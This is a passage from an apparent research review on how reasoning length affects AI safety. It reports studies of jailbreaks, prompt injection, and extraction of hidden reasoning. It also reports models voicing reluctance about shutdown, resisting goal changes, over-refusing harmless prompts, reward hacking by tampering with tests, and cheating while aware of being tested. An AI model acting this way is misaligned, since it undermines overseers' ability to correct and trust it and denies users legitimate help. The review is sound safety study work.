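Zaremba and colleagues read the attacks that had been graded as successful and found many of them doubtful. The rewriting often removed the harmful intent from the request, so answering no longer broke the target model's rules, but the automatic grader still compared the answer with the original request. In a related test, the model was asked how people had got away with plagiarism in the past and gave a general overview of the subject. The grader scored this as help with wrongdoing, although the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

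Grading errors can flatten the curve of attack success rate against reasoning budget. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 20% of a model's answers as harmful. A model that follows its rules perfectly will then have a measured attack success rate of 20%, and no amount of reasoning will reduce it. A flat line could therefore mean that more reasoning does not help, or that the remaining "successes" are grading errors.

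In a different test built from the same collection of questions, safety rose almost steadily with computation. Zaremba and colleagues kept 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's content policies and combined them with 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They measured safety by averaging the scores of the worst 10% of responses to each request. The requests here were less ambiguous and the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas the rewriting attacker could keep adapting until an attack worked.

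Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Requested level | 1 (least reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
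| Attacks from other levels that also worked (of 80) | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts rises, dips slightly and rises again. The dip is almost certainly noise. If every attempt at a level has the same chance of success, an average over 20 successes has a standard error of about 3.5 attempts at levels 2 to 4, far more than the difference of 1.2 between levels 2 and 3. The overall rise from level 1 to level 5 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

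The success rate of attacks from other levels falls until level 3 and is about the same at levels 3, 4 and 5. However, testers who could adapt to the model needed the most attempts at level 5. The dose at which the benefit seems to stop therefore depends on the measure, as with the two outcomes in the ibuprofen trial.

### Harmful requests split across a long document

Some harmful requests are hard to recognise because no single sentence states them. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which states the whole request. They placed the fragments in up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books and added a neutral question that asks the model to combine them. The model has to infer the request from the fragments and then decide whether to help.

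Fu and colleagues tested 15 models this way and varied the effort level for both sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss. The table shows the share of responses they counted as safe.

| Model and amount of surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-120b, no surrounding text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-120b, all lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
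| GPT-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

Every row rises with effort and never reverses. Without surrounding text, the larger model's curve is almost level after medium effort, but with 64,000 tokens of it, the curve still rises steeply at high effort. The effort level at which extra reasoning stops helping therefore depends on how hard the request is to piece together.

The overall figure of 27.0% for low effort needs some caution. Fu and colleagues tested three amounts of text, and two of the low-effort results were 72% and 12%, so an equally weighted average of the three cannot be below 28%. The reported figure must use some other weighting or contain an error. Safety also rises with effort at each length separately, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

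Fu and colleagues also report that GPT-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 311 characters at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high. The safe rate rose by about 32 points per 1,000 extra characters between low and medium effort, but by only about 8 between medium and high. The gains per doubling of length were closer, at 20 and 16 points, so the curve bends sharply when plotted against length but is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of length. These three levels are too few to determine what happens beyond high effort.

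In this study, an automatic judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the response fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. Safe responses therefore included partial help and failures to understand the task, as well as refusals. Fu and colleagues tested for such failures with harmless requests split up in the same way. GPT-oss-20b pieced these together correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, so confusion is unlikely to explain many of its safe responses.

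GPT-oss-20b's reasoning text suggests that the model recognised harm more often at higher effort. At low effort, it combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of responses, compared with 21.7% at medium effort and 13.0% at high. Cases where it noted a risk but helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Fu and colleagues point out that these labels of the reasoning text are observational and do not prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

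When the full request appeared in one piece, both models gave safe responses at least 98% of the time at their standard settings, however much text surrounded it. A dose-response study using only those requests would have almost no room to find an improvement.

### Refusing more of everything

A safe rate can also rise because a model refuses more requests of every kind. Ri and colleagues could check for this because they tested 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They chose difficult prompt sets of both kinds, since several popular sets of harmful prompts are now too easy to reveal differences between models. The table shows the results when the models reasoned normally.

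| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 92.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 91.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 71.4 |

A model that refused at random would have a sum of 100. Qwen3-8B and Olmo are not much better than random on these prompts, and most of the difference in their attack success rates comes from how readily each model refuses prompts in general.

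In an appendix, Ri and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned. They cut each reasoning chain at a fraction of its natural length and made the model answer. They also extended chains by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to continue. Unlike budget forcing with "Wait", this method inserts no outside text into the chain.

Up to the natural length, more reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B comply less, which matched the results with reasoning switched on and off. Beyond the natural length, neither compliance rate changed much for any model. A plot of attack success alone would show reasoning making three models more dangerous and GPT-OSS-20B safer, while a plot of over-refusal alone would show it improving those three and making GPT-OSS-20B worse. Together, the two plots give only weak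 evidence that reasoning helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of the two models Fu and colleagues tested, refuses more harmless prompts when it reasons more. Some of its improvement on Fu and colleagues' split-up requests may come from this tendency. Running the harmless versions of those requests at all three effort levels and counting the refusals could settle this.

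The doses in the two studies are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues set the same number of tokens for every prompt, whereas Ri and colleagues used fractions of each chain's length. A fifth of a 500-token chain is 100 tokens, while a fifth of a 5,000-token chain is 1,000. Fractions show how far into its reasoning a model settles on an answer, but they cannot give a token budget that suits all prompts.

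Truncation explains little here. Ri and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,384 tokens and made models answer at that limit, but at most 0.88% of the unmodified models' responses reached it.

The curves may change so little because the models settle on refusal or compliance early. Ri and colleagues took eight chains for each prompt, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight answers from every cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, they measure disagreement as

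4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the expected value would be 0.875. After the first fifth of the chain, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. A single dissenting answer out of eight gives 0.44, so an average below 0.2 means that all eight answers agreed in more than half of the cases.

Reasoning chains sometimes seem to switch between refusal and compliance without affecting the answer. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched sides at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from the chain as it stood before a switch and 100 from after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

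A few words about safety can have a large effect. Ri and colleagues tested a defence that starts the reasoning with a five-word reminder to think about safety first. With Olmo, attack success fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The sum of the two fell from 91.8 to 79.8, so the reminder did slightly more than make the model refuse at random. With Phi-4-Reasoning, the sum rose from 85.8 to 103.8 because over-refusal rose by more than twice as much as attack success fell.

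The content of the model's reasoning therefore seems to matter more for refusal than its length. The results in *RAPO* are consistent with this. On a set of disguised harmful requests, safety-related text made up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. On another set, this share fell as the attacks became more complex.

### Models trained to reason at a set length

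Training can give a researcher closer control over length than prompting does. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two L1 models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to match a length stated in the prompt. They trained the models further, rewarding both safe answers and the right length, and then tested them at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens on 60 jailbreak prompts, with one answer per prompt.

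The share of safe answers rose with the length of the reasoning chain, with no reported decline. Wu and colleagues found a flat curve for harmful requests. Several differences may explain this, since the prompts here were jailbreaks rather than plain requests, the models were smaller, and additional training had taught them to reason about safety at many lengths. The curve may partly show what that training taught the models to do when a prompt asks for a long or short chain.

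The sample is also small. Each prompt accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the safe rate, and a safe rate of 40% has a standard error of about 6 points, so differences between neighbouring lengths could easily be due to chance. For comparison, Balaji and colleagues found that storing each of a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the safe rate at 512 tokens from 40% to 10%. A dose-response study should therefore keep the model's numerical precision fixed across budgets.

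Guard models have a different task. They read a conversation between a user and another model and decide whether it is harmful. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason for different lengths before giving a verdict. They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful items the guard catches, FP is the number of harmless items it flags by mistake, and FN is the number of harmful items it misses. A perfect guard scores 1. Both kinds of mistake lower the score, so a guard cannot reach a high score simply by flagging everything, unless nearly everything is harmful.

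| Reasoning before the verdict | Standard safety tests (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One sentence, about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full length, about 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |

On the standard tests, one sentence of reasoning did as well as a chain 20 times as long. Full-length reasoning did better on custom policies, which are rules that the guard first sees during the test, such as a ban on tax advice or permission to use slurs in a game. However, it improved the score on only one of the two custom tests, from 0.837 to 0.882. On the other, both lengths scored 0.876.

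Each row of the table is a separately trained model, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. Sreedhar and colleagues avoided this problem by also training one model that can work with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning on made almost no difference on the standard tests (0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without) but raised the score on custom policies from 0.855 to 0.868. The results fit the pattern in the attack studies, where reasoning helped most when the prompt contained a specific rule for the model to apply.

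### Recent models with reasoning on and off

Some of the system cards for Anthropic's 2026 models, which report the models' safety tests, compare attack success with reasoning on and off. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested as a browser agent. With reasoning on, injected instructions succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. With the safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

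Other models show small differences in both directions. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers attacks on agents that operate a computer. Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of 0.43% with extended reasoning and 0.39% with standard reasoning. The older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 12.0% with extended reasoning and about 14.4% with standard reasoning.

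The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Rates this close to zero leave little room for a dose effect. Testers would need stronger attacks or many more scenarios to learn whether reasoning makes such a model more or less safe. They would also need more than two reasoning settings, because comparing only reasoning on and off cannot reveal a turning point between them.

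### Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

All the results so far are based on a model's final answer or action. Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning text, counting a failure if unsafe content appeared anywhere in it, whatever the final answer was. The table shows how the share of safe results changed as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Scoring the final answer | Scoring the reasoning |
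| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring injected instructions | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Keeping a secret | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by about 60 points |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Down by 20 to 40 points, depending on the model |

The examples in the two columns come from different models, but the averages over all 12 models show the same contrast. Two rising curves and one flat curve become falling curves when the researchers score the reasoning.

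Part of this reversal follows from the scoring rule. If a secret appears within the first 500 tokens of a chain, it is still there when the chain reaches 5,000 tokens, so extending a chain can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. Wu and colleagues express this as a probability. If each token has at least a probability p of being unsafe, given everything before it, then the probability of at least one unsafe token in a chain of L tokens is at least

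1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Since the score can only get worse as a chain grows, its curve cannot be a U or an inverted U except through chance differences between samples.

Whether the decline matters depends on what an attacker can see and what they want. If users can see the model's reasoning, a password that appears there has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. The same is true of dangerous instructions that the model writes out before refusing. But an attacker who injects instructions usually wants to change the final answer, so a model that considers the injected question in its reasoning and then ignores it has behaved correctly. This scoring rule can still count that as a failure.

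Hiding the reasoning from users does not fully protect it. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

A model that can use software tools while it reasons can also act before it gives an answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open-weight models that they could call tools during their reasoning, then giving them 750 prompts with injected instructions to make a particular call. Phi-4-Reasoning avoided an unsafe call on 100% of prompts at 100 reasoning tokens, but on about 87% at 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the size of the effect may differ in products that have them. But in such a product, an unsafe call could do harm as soon as the model made it, and a test that scored only the final answer would miss it.

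## Self-preservation, agent accidents and other behaviour

Larger reasoning budgets have no consistent effect on behaviour outside refusal and attacks. Models recommend honesty more often when they reason for longer, but agents have more collisions in a city that keeps moving while they reason. Answers to questions about being shut down also change, but the direction depends on the model.

### Questions about shutdown

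Gema and colleagues used three setups to vary the length of reasoning. In the controlled setup, the prompt included a token budget, a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and an instruction in capitals to use all the tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort levels instead of a numerical budget. In the natural setup, the prompt mentioned no budget. In the cautioned setup, the prompt included a budget and a note that the model did not need to use all of it.

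The choice of setup can reverse a curve. On logic puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate with longer reasoning in the controlled setup but less accurate in the other two. On a counting task padded with irrelevant Python code, longer reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy in all three setups, but most in the controlled one. Some of the drop in the controlled setup may come from the instruction to use every token.

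The safety results all come from the controlled setup. They cover nine models and 15 sets of 300 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions each. One set has 953 questions about self-preservation, including the one about being unplugged. The score is the share of answers that express no wish to avoid shutdown.

With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 60% to 47%, o3's rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed between 71% and 72%. With 953 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain Claude's drop. o3's rise is only about twice its standard error if the two scores are independent. The researchers asked each question three times per budget, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

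Claude's lowest score is close to 50%, what a model would get by choosing at random between two answers. The drop therefore shows that Claude stopped favouring acceptance of shutdown, but not that it clearly came to favour survival.

Claude's reasoning text also changed with the token budget. Without extended reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but mostly discussed its usefulness. With 16,384 tokens, it used more emotional language and wrote of "a deep reluctance", though it often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated.

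Longer reasoning may have brought out a preference that the model didn't state in short answers. But a model that has to fill 16,000 tokens on a one-line question may also run out of practical considerations and turn to introspection. Asking the same questions with the cautioned prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

Gema and colleagues singled out this question set because its trends were clear. Of the 135 combinations of question set and model, 112 were flat, noisy or saturated. Sixteen of the other 23 came from two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that became consistently less accepting of shutdown.

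The researchers counted a trend as clear if the score changed by more than 2 points and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If reasoning had no effect, comparing two budgets per combination would produce fewer than one clear trend by chance across the 135 combinations. Comparing every pair among five budgets would produce about six. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all 23 clear trends, but a few may be false.

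Choosing the clearest trend tends to exaggerate its size, because a result is more likely to stand out when chance has added to the real change. The test used so many questions that this can explain only a small part of Claude's 13 points. The larger problem is that the shutdown result is unrepresentative. It shows that more reasoning can make a model less accepting of shutdown, but not how often this happens. The full set of 135 combinations is better evidence of that, and most show little change. The models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

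Three of the question sets concern corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They test whether the model would accept a new goal that made it less, more or about equally helpful, honest and harmless. Several models scored lower with reasoning than without it, particularly when the new goal was beneficial. Further reasoning made little difference.

This drop followed by a plateau is monotonic. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning may account for the whole effect. However, turning on reasoning also changed the prompt from "Don't think" to an instruction to use every token, and an effect of the wording alone would produce the same curve. Testing the longer prompt with a very small budget, such as 50 tokens, would help separate the two explanations. If the score had already reached the plateau at that budget, the wording would be the more likely cause.

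### Preferences on paper

A model's written answers about shutdown may not match what it would do, and its multiple-choice answers may not measure a stable preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines models whose choices depend on an option's position. If a model always picks the first of two options and the researcher swaps their order half the time, the model picks each option 50% of the time, which looks like a balanced preference.

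*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* also tested Claude Opus 5 at every effort level. The share of responses with visible reasoning rose from 0 to 21.8%, but the model's choices depended on the position of the options as much as before. This is a weak test of the effect of long reasoning, because most responses never contained visible reasoning at any effort level. A shutdown study could ask each question with the options in both orders and report how often the model gives the same answer.

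*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) also measured what models recommend. The researchers wrote dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Six open-weight models chose between an honest and a dishonest option, immediately or after deliberating for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

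When the models answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. They were significantly more likely to do so after deliberating, and they generally became more honest the longer they deliberated. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with studies of humans, who tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

The content of the reasoning does not fully explain the effect. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from reasoning texts and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. It was right for about 97% of the texts that led to honest recommendations but only 53% of those that led to dishonest ones, roughly chance. They suggest that dishonest answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance, including more reasoning, tends to move the model towards honesty.

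Dishonest answers change more often than honest ones when the model answers the same dilemma again, but this does not by itself show that they are less stable. In two independent attempts, "honest then dishonest" is as likely as "dishonest then honest", so the expected number of switches is the same in each direction. If 80% of answers are honest, there are only a quarter as many dishonest answers, so they will switch at four times the rate.

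A more convincing test used equal numbers of reasoning chains that ended up switching from honest to dishonest and from dishonest to honest. The researchers made the model choose after every sentence. Runs of honest choices lasted longer than runs of dishonest ones, even in chains that ended dishonestly.

Yuan and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason can make it choose honesty before it has written any reasoning, so some of the difference between no deliberation and any deliberation may come from the instruction. The rise between 1 and 64 sentences is better evidence about the effect of length, but the range is short. At 20 words per sentence, 64 sentences come to fewer than 2,000 tokens, so a reversal at 10,000 tokens would lie far outside it.

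### Collisions while the agent thinks

*RT-Safe* measures actions instead of recommendations. Xu and colleagues had eight models guide an agent along 36 routes through a simulated city. At each step, the model sees a camera image and chooses one of 16 actions (moves, turns or waits), while pedestrians and vehicles keep moving. The simulator keeps separate counts of collisions that happen while the model is deciding and those that happen while the agent is acting. To compare three effort levels, the researchers ran 36 episodes for each model at each level, using the most crowded version of the city.

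On average, raising effort from the provider's default to the highest level tested increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. The share of episodes that reached the destination barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%. The share that reached it without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 0.7% to zero. Neither share leaves much room for a dose effect, so the collision counts are more informative.

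In five models, collisions rose with each increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had 18.6 per episode at low effort, 33.0 at medium and 81.2 at high. The other three models had the fewest collisions at the middle effort level.

| Model and effort | Collisions per episode | While deciding | While acting | Decisions per episode | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
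| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 36.8 | 29.2 | 7.5 | 72.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 28.2 | 24.6 | 3.6 | 60.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 31.5 | 29.0 | 2.5 | 53.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 25.3 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 113.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 18.9 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 56.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 64.9 | 60.7 | 4.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 38.2 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 80.7 | 3.5 |
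| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 20.9 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 55.0 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 46.6 | 44.7 | 1.8 | 56.0 | 24.2 |

At each higher level, all three models had fewer collisions while acting. Their collisions while deciding fell and then rose, and that rise accounts for the whole upturn in the totals.

The U shape in Sol's collisions mostly reflects how long Sol spent deciding. It had about four collisions per 100 seconds of deciding at every effort level, but its total deciding time per episode (decisions multiplied by seconds per decision) was about 744 seconds at low effort, 560 at medium and 699 at max. At medium effort, Sol needed fewer decisions than at low effort and made each one slightly faster. At max, it needed fewer still, but each took longer.

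Total deciding time does not explain Fable's collisions as well. The collision rate fell from about six per 100 seconds at low effort to about two at max. Fable also needed many more decisions at low effort, where 59% of its choices were waits or turns, compared with about 7% at high effort.

More reasoning did not improve every model's moves. GPT-6 Astra's collisions while acting rose from 3.3 at low effort to 8.0 at medium and 17.0 at max. Delay may still explain some of this increase, because a slow model acts on an outdated image.

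To study delay, Xu and colleagues also froze the city while the models decided. Collisions averaged 3.3 per episode with the city frozen and 40.7 with it moving. The prompts differed too, since the one for the moving city encouraged caution and warned against long moves. The researchers made this comparison only at default effort. Freezing the city at all three effort levels would show how reasoning affects the choice of move, apart from any effect of delay. Adding delays at a fixed effort level would show the effect of delay alone.

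The effort level at which collisions start to rise also depends on how quickly the provider runs the model, because that affects response times. Faster hardware could move the turning point even if the model wrote the same reasoning.

Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the effort comparison. The simulator can count one long contact several times, so the collisions are not independent, and the route is a better statistical unit. The researchers reran eight routes with different random seeds for four of the models, using three seeds in all. The standard deviation of Sol's average across seeds was 2.2 collisions.

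If the variation were similar on all routes and at all effort levels, the difference between two 36-route averages would have a standard error of about 1.5. Sol's drop from 36.8 to 28.2 would then be almost six standard errors, and its rise from 28.2 to 31.5 a little over two. But three seeds give only a very rough estimate of the variation, and allowing for that, the p-values are about 0.03 for the drop and 0.15 for the rise. The eight routes also had fewer collisions than average, so the variation on the full set is probably larger, and Sol's rise could easily be due to chance.

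The upturns for Fable and Sonnet are much larger, at 46 and 26 collisions per episode. Neither was among the four models that Xu and colleagues reran, so we don't know how much these models' results vary by chance.

### Cheating and medical errors

Reward hacking means earning credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varied the number of steps in a task. Hacking was rare with one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four, jumped at five, and levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

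The benchmark describes this trend as non-monotonic, although the slight fall at the end could be noise around a plateau. The dose here is the number of steps in the task, which may not track the number of reasoning tokens. The fifth step is also the first that the benchmark checks against criteria the agent cannot see, so the jump may come from the kind of check rather than the length of the task.

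*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that coding models typically first try to solve a problem honestly, then search the project's history for the solution when they get stuck. A larger reasoning budget could reduce this cheating by helping the model solve the problem honestly, or increase it by giving the model more time to look for shortcuts.

Some of the models recognised that they were being tested and cheated anyway. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice this. If noticing makes a model behave better, a safety curve could rise in testing without a matching improvement in normal use.

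A second model can monitor the reasoning text for signs of cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that such monitors generally work better when the reasoning is longer. Their score multiplies the share of misbehaviour cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. Longer reasoning therefore generally makes misbehaviour easier to detect, but not necessarily less frequent.

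Accuracy on medical questions can rise with more reasoning, but this does not show that dangerous mistakes become rarer. *MedPsy* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 12,549 medical questions. The model's accuracy rose from 59.5% with reasoning capped at 300 tokens to 60.1% at 600, 61.0% at 900, 62.0% at 1,500 and 63.2% without a cap.

The model also wrote longer final answers under tighter caps, averaging 677 tokens at the 300-token cap and 451 without a cap. It may have moved some of its reasoning into the answer. If so, the capped dose was larger than the reasoning-token count, and the accuracy curve understates the benefit of reasoning.

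In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 radiology questions, and a radiologist labelled wrong answers as high-risk if they could seriously harm a patient. With a reference text from a simple search, the models averaged 76.0% accuracy and made high-risk errors on 9.6% of questions. With a report from a multi-step search, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the rate of high-risk errors also rose, to 10.3%. This increase is small, but it shows why accuracy alone is not an adequate measure of safety.

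Wind and colleagues also gave some of the models a larger computing budget, usually by taking 20 answers and choosing the most common one. This changed the results by no more than a point. However, this method is parallel scaling, so a longer chain of reasoning might have a different effect.

### Shapes across behaviours

The table below leaves out studies that only switched reasoning on and off. Those studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models more or less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that switching on reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by 6 to 15 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models tested. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that it made mid-sized models safer but increased the risk of usable harmful advice from larger ones.

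| Behaviour | Study | Range of reasoning | Shape as reasoning grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting shutdown | Gema and colleagues | None to 16,384 tokens (low to high for o3) | Falls in Claude Sonnet 4, rises slightly in o3, flat in DeepSeek-R1 |
| Accepting a new goal | Gema and colleagues | As above | Drops once reasoning is on, then levels off, in several models |
| Recommending honesty | Yuan and colleagues | None to 64 sentences | Generally rises |
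| Avoiding collisions | Xu and colleagues | Three effort levels | Worsens in five models; improves, then worsens in three |
| Answering medical questions correctly | *MedPsy* | 300 tokens to no cap | Rises |
| Responding safely to split-up harmful requests | Fu and colleagues | Low to high effort | Rises, with smaller gains at the top |
| Ignoring injected instructions | Wu and colleagues | 100 to 16,000 tokens | Rises in most models |
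| Refusing openly harmful requests | Wu and colleagues | 100 to 16,000 tokens | Roughly flat |
| Resisting cognitive biases | Kraishan | Ceilings of 0 to 8,192 tokens | No reliable improvement |

The only curves in the table that change direction are for collisions, and each has just three points. Even if effort made no difference, the middle level would have the fewest collisions in about a third of models, so finding this in three out of eight is weak evidence for a general U shape. Claude Sonnet 5 is the best candidate for a real reversal because both changes are large. Its collisions fell by 17 per episode between low and high effort, mainly because it had fewer collisions while acting, and then rose by 26 as each decision took almost five times as long.

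## Why a curve may rise and then fall

Claude Sonnet 5's collisions fell and then rose because effort affected acting and deciding differently. Toxicologists explain many non-monotonic curves similarly, as the combined result of processes that each move in only one direction. The same could happen with refusal and other safety measures, though researchers have proposed several other mechanisms, some of which predict a flat curve.

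### Opposing processes

According to More and colleagues, a vitamin's U-shaped risk curve comes from the overlap of deficiency and poisoning. As an invented example, suppose that at a low, middle and high dose, deficiency harms 20, 5 and 1 people in a thousand, and poisoning harms 0, 2 and 15. The totals are 20, 7 and 16, so total harm falls and then rises, although harm from deficiency only falls and harm from poisoning only rises.

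More and colleagues also describe a 2004 paper in which the toxicologists Conolly and Lutz presented four non-monotonic responses as superimposed monotonic responses of different parts of a biological system. Conolly and Lutz noted that many other mechanisms are possible.

The sum of a rising process and a falling one turns at the dose where the first rises as fast as the second falls. If one process changes faster than the other over the whole range, there is no such dose and the total is monotonic over that range.

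A safe answer often requires more than one thing to go right, in which case the probabilities multiply. Suppose it requires two, with probabilities R(d) and K(d) at dose d, where K is the chance of the second given the first. The probability of a safe answer is then R(d) × K(d). If R rises and K falls as the dose increases, the product changes direction where their percentage changes cancel, for example where an extra token raises R by 0.01% of its value and lowers K by the same percentage.

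### A worked example

Consider a harmful request in disguise. To refuse it, a model has to recognise the harm and then stay on course, meaning that it does not later reason its way into helping. A simple model of this is

S(d) = (1 − exp(−ad)) × exp(−bd),

where d is the number of reasoning tokens. The first factor is the chance that the model has recognised the harm, and the second is the chance that it has stayed on course. The constants a and b are roughly the chances, per token, of recognising the harm and of going astray.

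At the peak, the slope of S is zero, which gives a × exp(−ad) = b × (1 − exp(−ad)). Rearranging gives

d* = (1/a) × ln(1 + a/b).

With the invented values a = 1/500 and b = 1/20,000, the peak is at 500 × ln 41, or about 1,860 tokens.

| Reasoning tokens (invented example) | Recognises the harm | Stays on course | Refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 39% | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% | 62% |
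| 1,000 | 86% | 95% | 82% |
| 1,860 | 98% | 91% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 45% | 45% |

The curve rises faster than it falls. It climbs 27 points between 500 and 1,860 tokens, and does not return to its 500-token level until about 9,700 tokens. A study that stopped at 4,000 tokens would show a decline of only 7 points.

The peak's location is a poor measure of how much damage long reasoning does. If b were a tenth as large, the peak would move only to about 3,000 tokens, but the refusal rate at 16,000 tokens would be 92% instead of 45%.

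The curve may also never rise. If the model recognises a share r of the requests before it reasons, the curve rises at first only when r is below a/(a + b), which is 97.6% here. For requests that are obvious from the start, the curve would therefore only fall, or stay almost flat if b is very small.

In the model, a chain that has gone astray never returns. If it returned with chance c per token, the share of chains on course would level off at c/(b + c) instead of falling to zero.

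Many formulas could fit the same refusal rates equally well, so a good fit would not confirm this explanation. Researchers would have to examine the reasoning chains, for example by cutting them off at several points and checking whether the model has detected the harm and would refuse. If the model never switched from refusing to complying as a chain continued, the second process would not exist, and any decline would need another cause.

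### Losing a correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check for accuracy on five models that reason about images. They cut each chain of reasoning after every line and made the model answer from what it had written so far. In 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones, the model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

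Some of these losses could be luck. If a model made a new random guess among four options at each of ten cuts, 94% of its chains would be right at least once, and 69% would end wrong after having been right. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing should produce more such losses on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right, but they found more on free-form questions. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain all the losses, though it may explain some.

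They also found that stopping chains early removed a lot of redundant reasoning but did not reduce the harmful kind. If the risk per token were constant, as in the worked example, shorter chains would lose fewer correct answers.

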